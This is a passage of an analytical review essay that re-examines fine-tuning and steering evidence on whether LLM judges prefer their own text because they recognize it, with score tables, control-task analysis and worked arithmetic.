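# Does Self-Recognition Cause Self-Preference in LLM Judges? The Evidence from Fine-Tuning and Activation Steering

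## What do self-recognition and self-preference mean, and what would show that one causes the other?

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score a text or choose the better of two. Developers use these judges to rank new models and provide training feedback, because human graders are slow and expensive. Since 2023, several studies have found that some judges favor text they wrote. One proposed explanation is that a judge recognizes its own writing and favors it for that reason. This is hard to test, because a judge that never sees an author's name may favor its own text for many other reasons.

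The bias matters first because it can distort benchmark scores. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compare the usual judging formats, in which a judge picks one of two answers, scores a single answer, or checks an answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria the answer meets or fails. Judges favored their own output in every format, most strongly when choosing between two answers. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical chat answers, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, which could be enough to reorder the leading models.

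Self-preference is also a worry in training, because in many pipelines a judge's scores act as the reward and the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. If the judge favors text like its own, the new model drifts toward the judge's habits, whether or not they are useful. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) adds that a judge that overrates models similar to itself also supervises them less strictly. The remedy depends on the cause. Disguising the author's style should reduce the bias if recognition causes it, but using judges from other model families looks more promising if the judge simply likes familiar prose.

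### Two measured behaviors

Here, self-recognition is a model's measured ability to tell its own outputs from other authors' texts. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others or choose them over others. Panickssery and colleagues call this the "prosaic" reading, in which "self" means only that the same underlying model produced the text, with no claim that the model has a concept of itself. The recognition task also doesn't involve memory. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of cognitive capabilities in language models, describes it as "amnesic authorship attribution", in which the model can use only the regularities of the text.

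Self-recognition and self-preference can each occur without the other. Panickssery and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 2, a small open model, to pick the longer of two news summaries. On one set of articles, this copy scored 0.535 for self-recognition, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and 0.804 for self-preference. Another copy, trained to recognize its own summaries, scored 0.592 for recognition and exactly 0.5 for preference. With all names hidden, the judges of medical answers in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked their own answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Revealing the names did not increase the effect. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that three of eight judges undervalued their own responses relative to human raters.

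Self-preference as defined here is not necessarily a fault, because a judge that wrote the better answer should choose it. The choice is legitimate when the judge's own answer is better by an independent standard of quality, and illegitimate when the other answer is better by that standard.

### From token probabilities to a score

In pairwise measurement the judge reads two texts, labeled 1 and 2, one of them its own. To measure recognition the prompt asks which text the judge wrote; to measure preference it asks which text the judge prefers. A language model answers by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the researchers read off the probabilities of "1" and "2". Since some probability goes to other tokens, they normalize:

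score = p(label of own text) / [p(label of own text) + p(label of other text)]

In a hypothetical example, the judge's own text comes first, and the judge gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "2" a probability of 0.18, with the rest going to other outputs. Its score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. When the researchers swap the texts, the judge gives each label 0.45, for a score of 0.50. The average of the two orders, 0.65, is the judge's self-preference score for this pair, and the mean over all pairs is its score for the dataset. A score of 0.5 means no preference for either text.

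The swap is necessary because the order of the texts strongly affects judges' choices. Panickssery and colleagues found that reversing the order also reversed the preference of GPT-4 in 25 percent of cases, of GPT-3.5 in 58 percent and of Llama 2 in 89 percent. A judge that always chooses the first text scores 1.0 in one order and 0.0 in the other, so it averages 0.5, the same as a judge with no preference. Averaging therefore removes the position bias, but it also pulls scores toward 0.5. For example, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, choosing between its own product descriptions and human ones, chose its own in 83 percent of the trials where order did not decide the outcome, but in only 63 percent of all trials.

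These scores also reflect the judge's confidence. If a judge prefers its own text with confidence 0.6 in every pair before training and 0.9 afterward, its score rises substantially even though its choices stay the same.

Individual measurement shows the judge one text at a time. For recognition, the prompt asks whether the judge wrote the text, yes or no. For preference, it asks for a rating from one to five, and the researchers average the five possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. To compare the results with pairwise scores, they divide the score for the judge's own text by the sum of its scores for both texts. This can produce a high recognition score even when the judge hardly ever claims a text. GPT-4 gave "yes" an average probability of only 0.039 on its own summaries and 0.013 on human ones, but dividing those averages in this way gives 0.75. Ratings tend to produce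 scores closer to 0.5. Ratings of 4.2 and 3.8 give 0.525, and even 5 and 1 give only 0.83. An individual preference score of 0.53 and a pairwise score of 0.65 are therefore not on the same scale.

When the alternative is a human text, a high self-preference score may also reflect a general preference for machine-written prose. Żatuchin re-analyzed an experiment in which five models chose between human descriptions and descriptions written by each of the five. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77 percent of the time. Beyond this shared preference, models favored their own text by about 2 percentage points, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero.

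### Four causal structures

Pombal and colleagues report that the two behaviors go together on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which automatic tests decide whether code works. The researchers asked nine judges whether they had written given pieces of code. When the judges recognized their own code, they wrongly passed it 1.88 times as often as failing code from unrelated models, compared with 0.72 times as often when they did not recognize it. At least four causal structures could produce this gap.

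Self-recognition may cause self-preference. If so, a judge recognizes its own writing from something in the text and rates it more favorably as a result, and removing the recognition should also remove the extra favor.

Alternatively, a judge may claim to have written a text because it rates the text as good. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, found signs of this in ten models, which tended to pick the best answer when the prompt asked for their own. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30 percent of the time. On such a test, a strong model appears to recognize itself merely because its answers are good. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found a related pattern when they asked ten models to name the author of a text from a list.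 The GPT and Claude families had written 40 percent of the longer texts but received 97.7 percent of the guesses, and the models' stated reasoning often linked those families with high quality.

Self-recognition and self-preference may share a common cause. The leading candidate is familiarity, which researchers measure as perplexity, or how much a text surprises a model. Wataoka and colleagues could compute perplexity for six of their judges, and four of the six favored low-perplexity text more than human raters did, whoever had written it. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity, so familiarity could separately lead the model to rate that text higher and to identify it as its own. There may be other common causes. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a model's next-token predictions become more certain when it reads its own text than when it reads another model's. *Extreme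 Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) raises the possibility that models treat a particular style as good and then reproduce it.

Finally, a model may use one internal signal to judge both authorship and quality, even when the prompts for each are worded differently. If it forms a single overall rating of each text and bases both answers on that rating, the two scores will almost necessarily agree. When Davidson and colleagues changed their prompt from asking which answer the model had written to asking which it preferred, the overall pattern of choices stayed the same. If the two judgments were separate but shared a common cause, an experimenter could in principle change one without the other, but here both depend on the same rating.

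### What an intervention adds

Correlations alone cannot distinguish these structures. An intervention does better because the experimenter sets the level of recognition, which might otherwise depend on the quality or familiarity of the text. If preference then changes, we know at least that something in the intervention changed it.

Researchers use fine-tuning and steering for this purpose. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a small set of labeled examples. Panickssery and colleagues used it in 2024 to teach GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. Steering leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers add or subtract a direction, called the steering vector, in the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) while it runs. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work by Ackerman and Panickssery, who found a vector that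 made Llama 3 8B Instruct claim or deny writing a text. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) later applied steering to self-preference.

Fine-tuning and steering can both have off-target effects, meaning they change something other than the property the experimenter meant to change. A judge trained on hundreds of two-way questions about authorship may become more confident in its answer to any two-way question, which will shift its preference score for reasons unrelated to authorship. A steering vector derived from a model's own text may also carry fluency or a polite assistant's tone. These effects weaken the causal inference because they, rather than recognition, may have changed the preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about attempts to correct the bias, warning that interventions "risk catching the wrong culprit"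 unless researchers first separate the bias from a judge's plain uncertainty.

### Three claims under one slogan

"Recognition causes preference" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them may leave the others untouched.

The most modest claim is that raising a judge's self-recognition can raise its self-preference. One clean experiment on one model would establish it.

A much stronger claim is that self-recognition causes ordinary self-preference, in judges that nobody has trained or steered. Showing that recognition can cause self-preference does not show that it usually does. For the stronger claim to hold, unmodified judges must recognize their own text, and the survey of earlier work in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the evidence on this conflicts. Panickssery and colleagues found GPT-4 to be 73.5 percent accurate at telling its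 summaries from those of two other models and humans, while Bai and colleagues found ten newer models close to chance. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, illustrate the gap between the two claims. Their ten judges scored sets of story ideas that models had selected from a common list. With no labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. But a label reading "your own selection" raised scores relative to a label naming another language model, whether or not it was true. Information about authorship can evidently change a verdict even where judges show no sign of supplying that information themselves.

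The remaining claim is that recognizing a particular summary causes the judge to prefer that summary. Panickssery and colleagues distinguish this from their own hypothesis, which is about a model's general capability, and concede that their control experiments cannot support it. Suppose training improves recognition on fifty pairs of summaries and raises preference on a different fifty. Average recognition and average preference would both rise, even though recognition did not lead to preference in any pair.

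### Four tests for the evidence

An experiment that changes a judge from outside supports a causal link to the extent that it meets these conditions.

1. The intervention changes recognition. The judge has to get better or worse at separating its own texts from those of others, including texts outside the training set. Claiming authorship more often across the board does not count. One model in the study by Bai and colleagues, GLM-4.5, claimed nearly half of all the texts it saw, most of them wrongly.

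2. Preference follows. It should move in the same direction as recognition, and downward as well as upward, so that a judge which loses the ability to recognize its text also loses some of its favor for it. To support the claim about single texts, the two changes must fall on the same pairs.

3. Unrelated judgments stay put. The judge should do no better or worse, and become no more confident, at saying which summary is longer. Its choices between two texts by other authors should not shift either. If they do, the intervention has probably moved a general rating of quality or a taste for some style.

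4. Quality stays fixed. The judge should see the same texts before and after the intervention, since a model that writes better after training may deserve its higher marks. Some of the pairs should also be ones in which an independent standard puts the other text ahead. On those pairs a judge that has merely become a better grader will move away from its own text, while a judge whose self-preference has grown will move toward it.

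## What happens to self-preference when a model is trained to recognize its own writing?

The claim that self-recognition causes self-preference began with an experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, who trained two language models to pick out their own news summaries and then asked the trained models which summaries they preferred. On the whole, the better a model was at picking out its own summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers posted a preprint in April 2024 and presented a revised version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year.

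The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. A user of OpenAI's developer forum noted in *Deprecation notice* (2026) that two preview versions of GPT-4 were no longer available through the company's API. We therefore can't infer from the results how biased current judges are, but they are still evidence about whether recognition can cause preference.

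### The summaries and the two questions

The researchers took 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include a human-written summary of every article. They had the three models summarize the same articles, in one sentence of at most 30 words for XSUM and in three or four short lines of highlights for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so that each model chose its most probable next token at every step and produced a single, typical summary per article. They also removed bullet points and matched the punctuation and opening capitals to the human summaries, so that formatting would not reveal who wrote each summary.

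The same three models served as judges. In the pairwise test, a judge read the article and two summaries, one of them its own. With the recognition prompt, the judge read that some of the summaries were its own and others had written the rest, and had to identify which of the two it had written. With the preference prompt, it read that the user needed to select the better summary, and had to choose the one it preferred. The prompts were otherwise almost the same, with identical opening instructions, the same layout for the texts and a required answer of "1" or "2". A model trained on one prompt could easily give the same answers to the other.

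### The judges before training

GPT-4 recognized its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy and was the only judge with much ability to do so. All three judges found human summaries the easiest to tell from their own, and Llama 2 could tell its own only from those. GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its summaries from GPT-4's. GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, although Panickssery and colleagues had expected a judge to do better when the other author was less like it.

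The researchers report that all three judges were more than 50 percent accurate, but the two weaker ones only barely. GPT-3.5 had a recognition score of 0.535 on XSUM and 0.481 on CNN/DailyMail, and Llama 2 scored 0.514 and 0.505. Even GPT-4's ability may not extend far beyond news summaries. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 recognized its own ten-sentence fables more accurately than GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 was right less than half the time.

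Self-preference followed much the same pattern. GPT-4's preference score was 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail. GPT-3.5 mildly favored its own summaries on XSUM (0.582) and disfavored them on CNN/DailyMail (0.431), while Llama 2 stayed within about 0.01 of 0.5 on both. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which had little recognition or self-preference to begin with, but not GPT-4. The experiment can therefore show what happens when training adds recognition to a judge, but not where GPT-4's existing preference came from.

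The weaker judges also answered mostly by position. The reversal rates of 25 percent for GPT-4, 58 percent for GPT-3.5 and 89 percent for Llama 2 are averages over both questions and both datasets, and the individual rates varied considerably. On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 reversed only 9 percent of its preferences but 38 percent of its answers about authorship. Llama 2 reversed nearly every answer on that dataset for both questions.

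If a judge picks the second summary in both orders, only its confidence contains information about authorship. Suppose Llama 2 gives the label of its own summary a probability of 0.30 when that summary comes first and 0.72 when it comes second. It has chosen the second summary both times, but the average is 0.51, which counts as very slight recognition. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged in their first preprint that the averaged probabilities are the only quantitative distinction left in such cases, but they dropped the remark from the NeurIPS version.

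Averaging also makes the size of a score depend on how strong the position bias is. Let d be the judge's lean toward its own text and b its bias toward one position, both measured in log-odds, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. If the two influences simply add up, the score for a pair is

score = ½ [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]

With a lean of 1, the score is 0.73 if there is no position bias and 0.55 if the position bias is 3. Training that only weakened the position bias would therefore move both recognition and preference scores away from 0.5, and across a set of judges the two could rise together without either causing the other. But weakening the position bias can only magnify a lean the judge already has, so it cannot turn a preference for other authors' summaries into a preference for the judge's own.

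### How the training worked

For each dataset, the researchers used 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. They paired the judge's own summary of a training article with a summary of the same article by one of the other two models or the human writer. They describe the full runs sometimes as 500 articles and sometimes as 500 examples, so the number of training pairs is unclear. One pair per article for each alternative author would make 1,500 pairs.

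Each pair went into the recognition prompt, followed by the correct answer, a single token: "1" or "2". No training example asked about preference or quality. The training procedure then adjusted the judge's weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

loss = −log p(correct label)

The loss is 0.69 when the judge gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, 0.11 at 0.9, and 0.01 at 0.99. Because the loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 1, training keeps pushing the judge toward certainty, even on pairs it already gets right.

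The researchers trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API and Llama 2 with their own code. For Llama 2, they stored the weights at reduced precision, went through the examples once and used a learning rate of 0.00005. Besides the full runs, they trained copies of both models on just two examples and others on ten, which allows a rough comparison of different amounts of training data. They also trained copies on control tasks, such as picking the longer summary.

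After training, each judge answered the two questions about summaries of held-out articles from its own dataset and of articles from the other dataset. The models had written these summaries before the training, so a judge whose preference changed was not reacting to better summaries.

### GPT-3.5 learned the task, and its preference followed

These are the pairwise scores that Panickssery and colleagues published for GPT-3.5 before and after recognition training.

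| Training | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN/DailyMail recognition | CNN/DailyMail preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| 2 XSUM examples | 0.631 | 0.618 | 0.453 | 0.376 |
| 10 XSUM examples | 0.674 | 0.657 | 0.489 | 0.421 |
| 500 XSUM articles | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| 2 CNN/DailyMail examples | 0.620 | 0.587 | 0.497 | 0.423 |
| 10 CNN/DailyMail examples | 0.649 | 0.627 | 0.587 | 0.487 |
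| 500 CNN/DailyMail articles | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |

With full training, recognition and preference both rose steeply on articles the judge had not seen. The effect also carried over between datasets. After training on one-sentence XSUM summaries, GPT-3.5 scored 0.738 for recognition and 0.750 for preference on the longer CNN/DailyMail summaries. It must have learned something about GPT-3.5's summaries that holds for both formats. That could be a general mark of authorship, or a simpler feature that happens to separate GPT-3.5 from the other authors in both datasets.

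Training also made the judge more confident. When the researchers plotted the two scores for individual pairs, the points clustered near 0.5 and in the corners where both scores are very high or very low. A pair falls near 0.5 if the judge chooses the same position with near certainty in both orders, and in a corner if it chooses the same summary with near certainty.

The published counts show that greater confidence is not the main reason for GPT-3.5's higher scores. Before training, whichever summary came first, the model preferred its own XSUM summary for 30 percent of pairs and the other author's for 12 percent. For the other 58 percent, its choice depended on the order. After full training on XSUM, it preferred its own summary in both orders for 85 percent of pairs and the other author's for 6 percent, and its choice depended on the order for 9 percent.

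Weaker position bias isn't enough to explain the change either. On CNN/DailyMail, untrained GPT-3.5 consistently preferred the other author's summary in 33 percent of pairs and its own in 15 percent. If training had only weakened the position bias, this lean toward other authors would have grown. Instead, full training on CNN/DailyMail authorship labels reversed it, and the model consistently preferred its own summary in 96 percent of pairs and the other author's in 1 percent.

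It is less clear that the judge came to prefer its own summaries because it recognized them. After full training, its scores for the two questions were nearly identical, 0.896 and 0.898 on XSUM and 0.959 and 0.970 on CNN/DailyMail. The judge may have learned to pick its own summary whichever question it was asked. In that case, the preference score after training would be a second measurement of recognition. Fine-tuning on one-token answers can do this sort of damage. In their first preprint, Panickssery and colleagues mention that some of the trained models, when asked to summarize an article, produced only the characters "1" and "2".

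Ratings of single summaries offer a partial check, because the judge sees only one summary at a time and doesn't have to choose. Panickssery and colleagues claim the linear trend only for the pairwise test, but they also publish the single-summary scores, with summaries by Claude 2 added to the set. Some of these scores suggest that training changed how highly the judge rated the texts. After full training on XSUM, GPT-3.5's preference score against human summaries in that dataset rose from 0.528 to 0.753, which is about what a judge would get by rating its own summary 4.5 out of five and the human one 1.5. Its recognition score against human summaries also rose, from 0.581 to 0.778.

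Against GPT-4's summaries, full training on CNN/DailyMail raised GPT-3.5's single-summary recognition score from 0.493 to 0.721 on that dataset, but its preference score barely moved, from 0.492 to 0.494. (The caption of the published table labels these preference scores as recognition scores, apparently by mistake.) When the same judge saw summaries in pairs, its preference score averaged 0.970 across the three other authors. If those authors count equally, its score against GPT-4 alone was at least 0.91. So this judge picked its own summary over GPT-4's with high confidence when it saw both, but rated them about equally when it saw them separately.

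Small preferences are hard to see in ratings, but the same judge's rating score against human summaries rose from 0.516 to 0.625, so the scale could register a change. In the comparison with GPT-4, training clearly improved recognition, but the rating score did not rise with it. This counts against the idea that a judge automatically values text more when it recognizes the text as its own, and it fits the suspicion that part of the pairwise effect comes from the form of the question.

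### Llama 2's results are hard to use

Panickssery and colleagues state that both models exceeded 90 percent accuracy at self-recognition after full training. This is about right for GPT-3.5. When trained and tested on the same dataset, it was correct on 94 percent of XSUM pairs and 99 percent of CNN/DailyMail pairs, counting only pairs for which it gave the same answer in both orders.

None of the published self-recognition figures for Llama 2 reaches 90 percent. After full training on XSUM, its recognition score on XSUM was 0.454, lower than the untrained model's 0.514. After full training on CNN/DailyMail, it scored 0.592 on that dataset, where position still decided 93 percent of its answers about authorship. Its highest figure is 89 percent, which comes from the counts of choices on XSUM and covers only the pairs that position did not decide.

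Those counts are hard to reconcile with the scores. The clearest conflict concerns the copy of Llama 2 trained on two XSUM examples, which has a recognition score of 0.799 on CNN/DailyMail even though position decided its answer in 95.2 percent of pairs. When position decides, the judge gives its own summary a probability below 0.5 in one of the two orders, so the average for that pair cannot exceed 0.75. Even if every other probability were as high as possible, the overall score could not exceed 0.762. Either the two tables describe different measurements or at least one of them contains an error.

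More training did not produce more self-preference in Llama 2, either. In all four combinations of training and test dataset, the fully trained model had a lower preference score than the model trained on two examples. On CNN/DailyMail, training on two XSUM examples apparently raised Llama 2's preference score from 0.505 to 0.905, while training on 500 XSUM articles raised it only to 0.788. A model is very unlikely to learn what its own writing looks like from two examples. In the single-summary tests, full recognition training left Llama 2's scores close to 0.5 on both questions.

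### What the trend line represents

The best-known result of the experiment is a plot of preference scores against recognition scores, on which the points rise roughly along a straight line. Each point shows one judge's average scores over all the pairs in one dataset, so the line means that judges with higher recognition scores tend to have higher preference scores. The researchers separately used correlations across individual pairs to examine whether a given judge prefers the particular summaries it recognizes.

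Panickssery and colleagues trained two base models in eight ways, three on self-recognition and five on control tasks. They used each of two datasets for training, which produced 32 trained judges. They tested every judge on both datasets, giving 64 data points, and the three untrained models add six more.

The 64 points are far from independent. All 32 judges are copies of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2, and they judged summaries of the same articles. Only 12 of them were trained to recognize their own writing, and only four received that training in full. Eleven of the points lie within 0.001 of 0.5 on both axes because the researchers had trained those judges to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. Such judges would score about 0.5 on both measures however recognition and preference were related.

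The trend is also much clearer for GPT-3.5 than for Llama 2. Among the judges with recognition training, the published scores give a correlation of 0.99 across GPT-3.5's twelve points and 0.77 across Llama 2's twelve. Even the 0.77 may not mean much, given the conflicts in Llama 2's figures. The experiment therefore offers only two cases from which to generalize to other language models, and the Llama 2 case is doubtful.

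### Did any training lower recognition?

If self-recognition causes self-preference, reducing self-recognition should also reduce self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues write that they fine-tuned models "to increase or decrease self-recognition", but they list no run meant to decrease it, such as training a judge on reversed authorship labels.

The large decreases came from training on control tasks. A copy of GPT-3.5 trained on CNN/DailyMail to pick the longer summary fell from 0.481 to 0.169 in self-recognition on that dataset, and a copy trained to pick the summary with more vowels fell to 0.176. Their self-preference scores fell from 0.431 to 0.188 and 0.171, respectively.

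The copy trained on length named the wrong summary in both orders for 75 percent of pairs, so it separated its own summaries from the others quite well but attached the wrong answer to them. Most likely it was still answering the question about length. A judge that can't recognize its own writing scores 0.5, so it would be misleading to say that these judges had lost that ability.

A few runs meant to improve self-recognition lowered it instead. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on two XSUM examples reduced its recognition score on CNN/DailyMail slightly, from 0.481 to 0.453, and its preference score fell from 0.431 to 0.376. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on two CNN/DailyMail examples reduced its recognition score on XSUM much more, from 0.514 to 0.357, but its preference score barely changed, from 0.511 to 0.502.

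A proper test of whether reducing self-recognition weakens self-preference would start with a judge that both recognizes and favors its own text, then lower its recognition to chance. GPT-4 was the only clear candidate among the three models. Without such a test, the evidence for a causal effect comes almost entirely from raising recognition in GPT-3.5.

### What the researchers concluded

Panickssery and colleagues present the results as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognize it. They say that the correlation alone does not prove this, and that proof would require examining a model's internal mechanisms with tools that did not yet exist. They also note that they studied only summarization and a small number of models, and that they trained recognition on one narrow kind of text. In the first preprint, they also conceded that even a diverse set of control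 tasks could support the causal hypothesis but not fully validate it, a passage the NeurIPS version omits.

Both versions nevertheless end with the stronger claim that potential confounders cannot explain the correlation, which the main experiment doesn't establish. After training on authorship labels, GPT-3.5 chose its own summaries far more often when asked for its preference. It could have recognized its text and favored it for that reason, or it could have given one learned answer to two similar questions. The case against confounders rests on the control tasks and a separate test for reverse causation.

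## Do the control experiments rule out a common cause?

To check that their result did not come from fine-tuning in general, Panickssery and colleagues trained further copies of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on tasks without authorship labels. One copy learned to pick the longer of two summaries, another the one with more vowels, and another the more readable one by the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which favors short sentences and short words. Two more learned to ignore the summaries, one from training answers that were always "1" and the other from random answers.

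The prompts for length, vowels and readability were almost word-for-word copies of the authorship prompt, except for the question. This design is sensible because any general side effect of training a judge on one-token answers should also appear with these control prompts.

The researchers report that the control models "can be placed in the same linear trend" as the models trained on authorship, and they take this as confirmation that fine-tuning introduced no confounder. But the interpretation also depends on how far each model moved along the line. If the control models stayed close to the untrained model, authorship labels had a specific effect, but if they moved along the line, recognition and preference can change together without authorship labels.

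### Where the control models landed

These are the published pairwise scores for the copies of GPT-3.5 that learned the three text-based tasks.

| Training | XSUM recognition | XSUM preference | CNN/DailyMail recognition | CNN/DailyMail preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Length, on XSUM | 0.572 | 0.567 | 0.474 | 0.427 |
| Length, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
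| Vowels, on XSUM | 0.600 | 0.598 | 0.416 | 0.326 |
| Vowels, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Readability, on XSUM | 0.405 | 0.399 | 0.505 | 0.531 |
| Readability, on CNN/DailyMail | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.617 | 0.629 |

The table leaves out the copies that learned to ignore the summaries, because their scores of about 0.5 are not evidence about how recognition and preference are related.

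Some of the other copies scored close to the untrained model. Length training on XSUM, for example, changed the CNN/DailyMail scores by less than 0.01. In others, both scores changed a lot and moved together. Recognition and preference changed in the same direction in ten of the twelve combinations of training and test dataset. The correlation across the twelve points is 0.98, almost the same as the 0.99 for the copies trained on authorship. Panickssery and colleagues would therefore have found a positive correlation even without the GPT-3.5 judges trained on authorship.

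Both scores sometimes rose. After readability training on CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 picked its own summary in both orders for 63 percent of pairs when asked which it wrote and 61 percent when asked which it preferred, up from 15 percent for each question. Training on ten examples with authorship labels changed both scores less.

The controls do show, however, that general side effects of fine-tuning cannot account for the large rise in both measures. No control task brought GPT-3.5 above 0.63 on either measure, whereas full authorship training on CNN/DailyMail brought it above 0.95 on both. The rise required authorship labels, or at least a task that separates GPT-3.5's summaries from the others about as well as those labels do.

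Even this conclusion is doubtful for Llama 2. Authorship training on XSUM raised its preference score on CNN/DailyMail, but most of the control training on XSUM did too. The score rose to 0.794 after training on readability, 0.804 on length, 0.903 on vowels and 0.753 on random answers, so the increase does not appear to be specific to authorship labels.

Like its authorship scores, Llama 2's control scores conflict with the counts of its choices. Its highest scores, 0.949 for recognition and 0.933 for preference, came from a copy trained to answer "1" every time, even though position decided 97.6 percent of that copy's answers about authorship. These results can't support an argument for or against the causal hypothesis.

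A later experiment had a more convincing control, though it measured a different outcome. *Self-Recognition Finetuning can Reverse and Prevent Emergent Misalignment* reports that authorship training can undo emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that some models develop after training on narrow, harmful examples. The control, training on picking the longer summary in the same format, had only a minimal effect. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, length training on CNN/DailyMail more than halved GPT-3.5's self-preference score on that dataset.

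### One learned answer to two questions

The direction in which the control models' scores moved suggests a reason. On XSUM, training on length or vowels raised GPT-3.5's recognition score, and training on readability lowered it. On CNN/DailyMail, these effects were reversed. Recognition followed this pattern in all twelve combinations and preference in ten. The two exceptions were small, and both were for length on XSUM.

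Summary length would explain why opposite tasks pushed the scores in opposite directions if GPT-3.5's summaries tend to be longer than the alternatives on XSUM and shorter on CNN/DailyMail, and if each trained judge partly goes on answering the question it learned. A judge trained to find the longer summary would then pick the longer one both when asked which it wrote and when asked which it prefers, so its scores would depend on how often its own summary is the longer one. This is an inference from the scores, because Panickssery and colleagues do not publish the lengths.

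Fine-tuned models are known to keep answering as they were trained to, even when the prompt asks for something else. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) trained mT5, a multilingual model, on a task whose only answers were "True" and "False". After 500 training steps, more than 99 percent of its outputs were "True" or "False" even when the prompt asked for a translation from English to German. The model carried over the form of its answers rather than the content of a particular question. Still, if training can make a model answer a translation request with "True", it could plausibly make a model respond to the authorship and preference prompts as if they were the same, since those prompts are so similar.

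The control tasks were more related to authorship than they look. If a judge's own summaries tend to be longer or shorter than the others in a dataset, then training it on length also teaches it something that distinguishes its own summaries. A better control would use pairs in which the judge's own summary is the longer one exactly half the time.

### When is a cue a confounder?

In their first preprint, Panickssery and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Suppose a model recognizes its own writing by its verbosity. Training it to judge verbosity might then raise both self-recognition and self-preference, but verbosity would be how the model recognizes itself, not a confounder. They conclude that testing more candidate confounders can strengthen their case only up to a point, because some will turn out to be legitimate explanations of recognition.

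The argument is right that recognition has to work through some feature of the text. A judge that isn't told who wrote a text can only use features such as length, word choice and punctuation, and we shouldn't treat each of these as a rival explanation to recognition. But whether verbosity is a confounder depends on how it affects preference. A judge might notice that a summary is long, conclude that it wrote the summary, and prefer it because of that conclusion. Or it might use length to answer the authorship question and separately think that longer summaries are better. In the second case, verbosity is a common cause, and recognition doesn't cause the preference. Training on length could raise both the recognition and preference scores in either case.

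The argument also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If a control task changes neither score, the effect of authorship labels appears specific, and if it changes both, the argument is that the task must have trained a cue for recognition. Only a model with much more preference than its recognition would predict could still count against the hypothesis. The copy of Llama 2 trained on XSUM length is one, scoring 0.535 for recognition and 0.804 for preference on CNN/DailyMail. Panickssery and colleagues do not discuss this result, which may be an error given the problems with the Llama 2 figures.

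The argument also doesn't fit GPT-3.5's largest changes very well. A judge that recognizes itself by length should do better than chance at picking out its own summaries. The copies trained on length and vowels in CNN/DailyMail did far worse than chance, so they weren't using length to recognize themselves.

### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows how little the trend line can tell us about causes. Imagine a judge that answers both questions from a single cue, such as length or a turn of phrase. The cue favors the judge's own text with a strength of 0.4, measured in log-odds. The authorship answer uses the cue at full weight, and the preference answer uses it at a weight of 0.8. Training multiplies the influence of the cue by some number k. With σ again standing for the logistic function, the scores are

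recognition = σ(k × 0.4)

preference = σ(k × 0.8 × 0.4)

Before training, k is 1 and the scores are 0.60 and 0.58. If training multiplies the cue's influence by five, they become 0.88 and 0.83, so recognition and preference rise together although neither affects the other. A negative k, which would mean that training attached the cue to the wrong answer, also keeps the judge close to the same line. With k at −4, the scores are 0.17 and 0.22, not far from those of the copy trained on length in CNN/DailyMail.

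In a second hypothetical judge, recognition causes preference. The judge uses the cue to estimate authorship, with log-odds of k × 0.4, and multiplies those log-odds by 0.8 to decide which text it prefers. Its scores match the first judge's at every value of k, so we could not tell the two apart using training data that changes only k.

An experimenter could distinguish the causal judge from the common-cause judge by changing recognition while leaving the cue unchanged. If either judge stopped using the cue to decide authorship, its recognition score would fall to 0.5. The causal judge's preference score would also fall to 0.5, but the common-cause judge's would stay at 0.58. Fine-tuning on authorship labels doesn't isolate recognition in this way, because it can change the weight of a feature for every question at once.

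### Confidence alone is not enough

The simplest common cause would be that training made the judge more confident, which makes its scores on both questions more extreme as long as it leans the same way on both.

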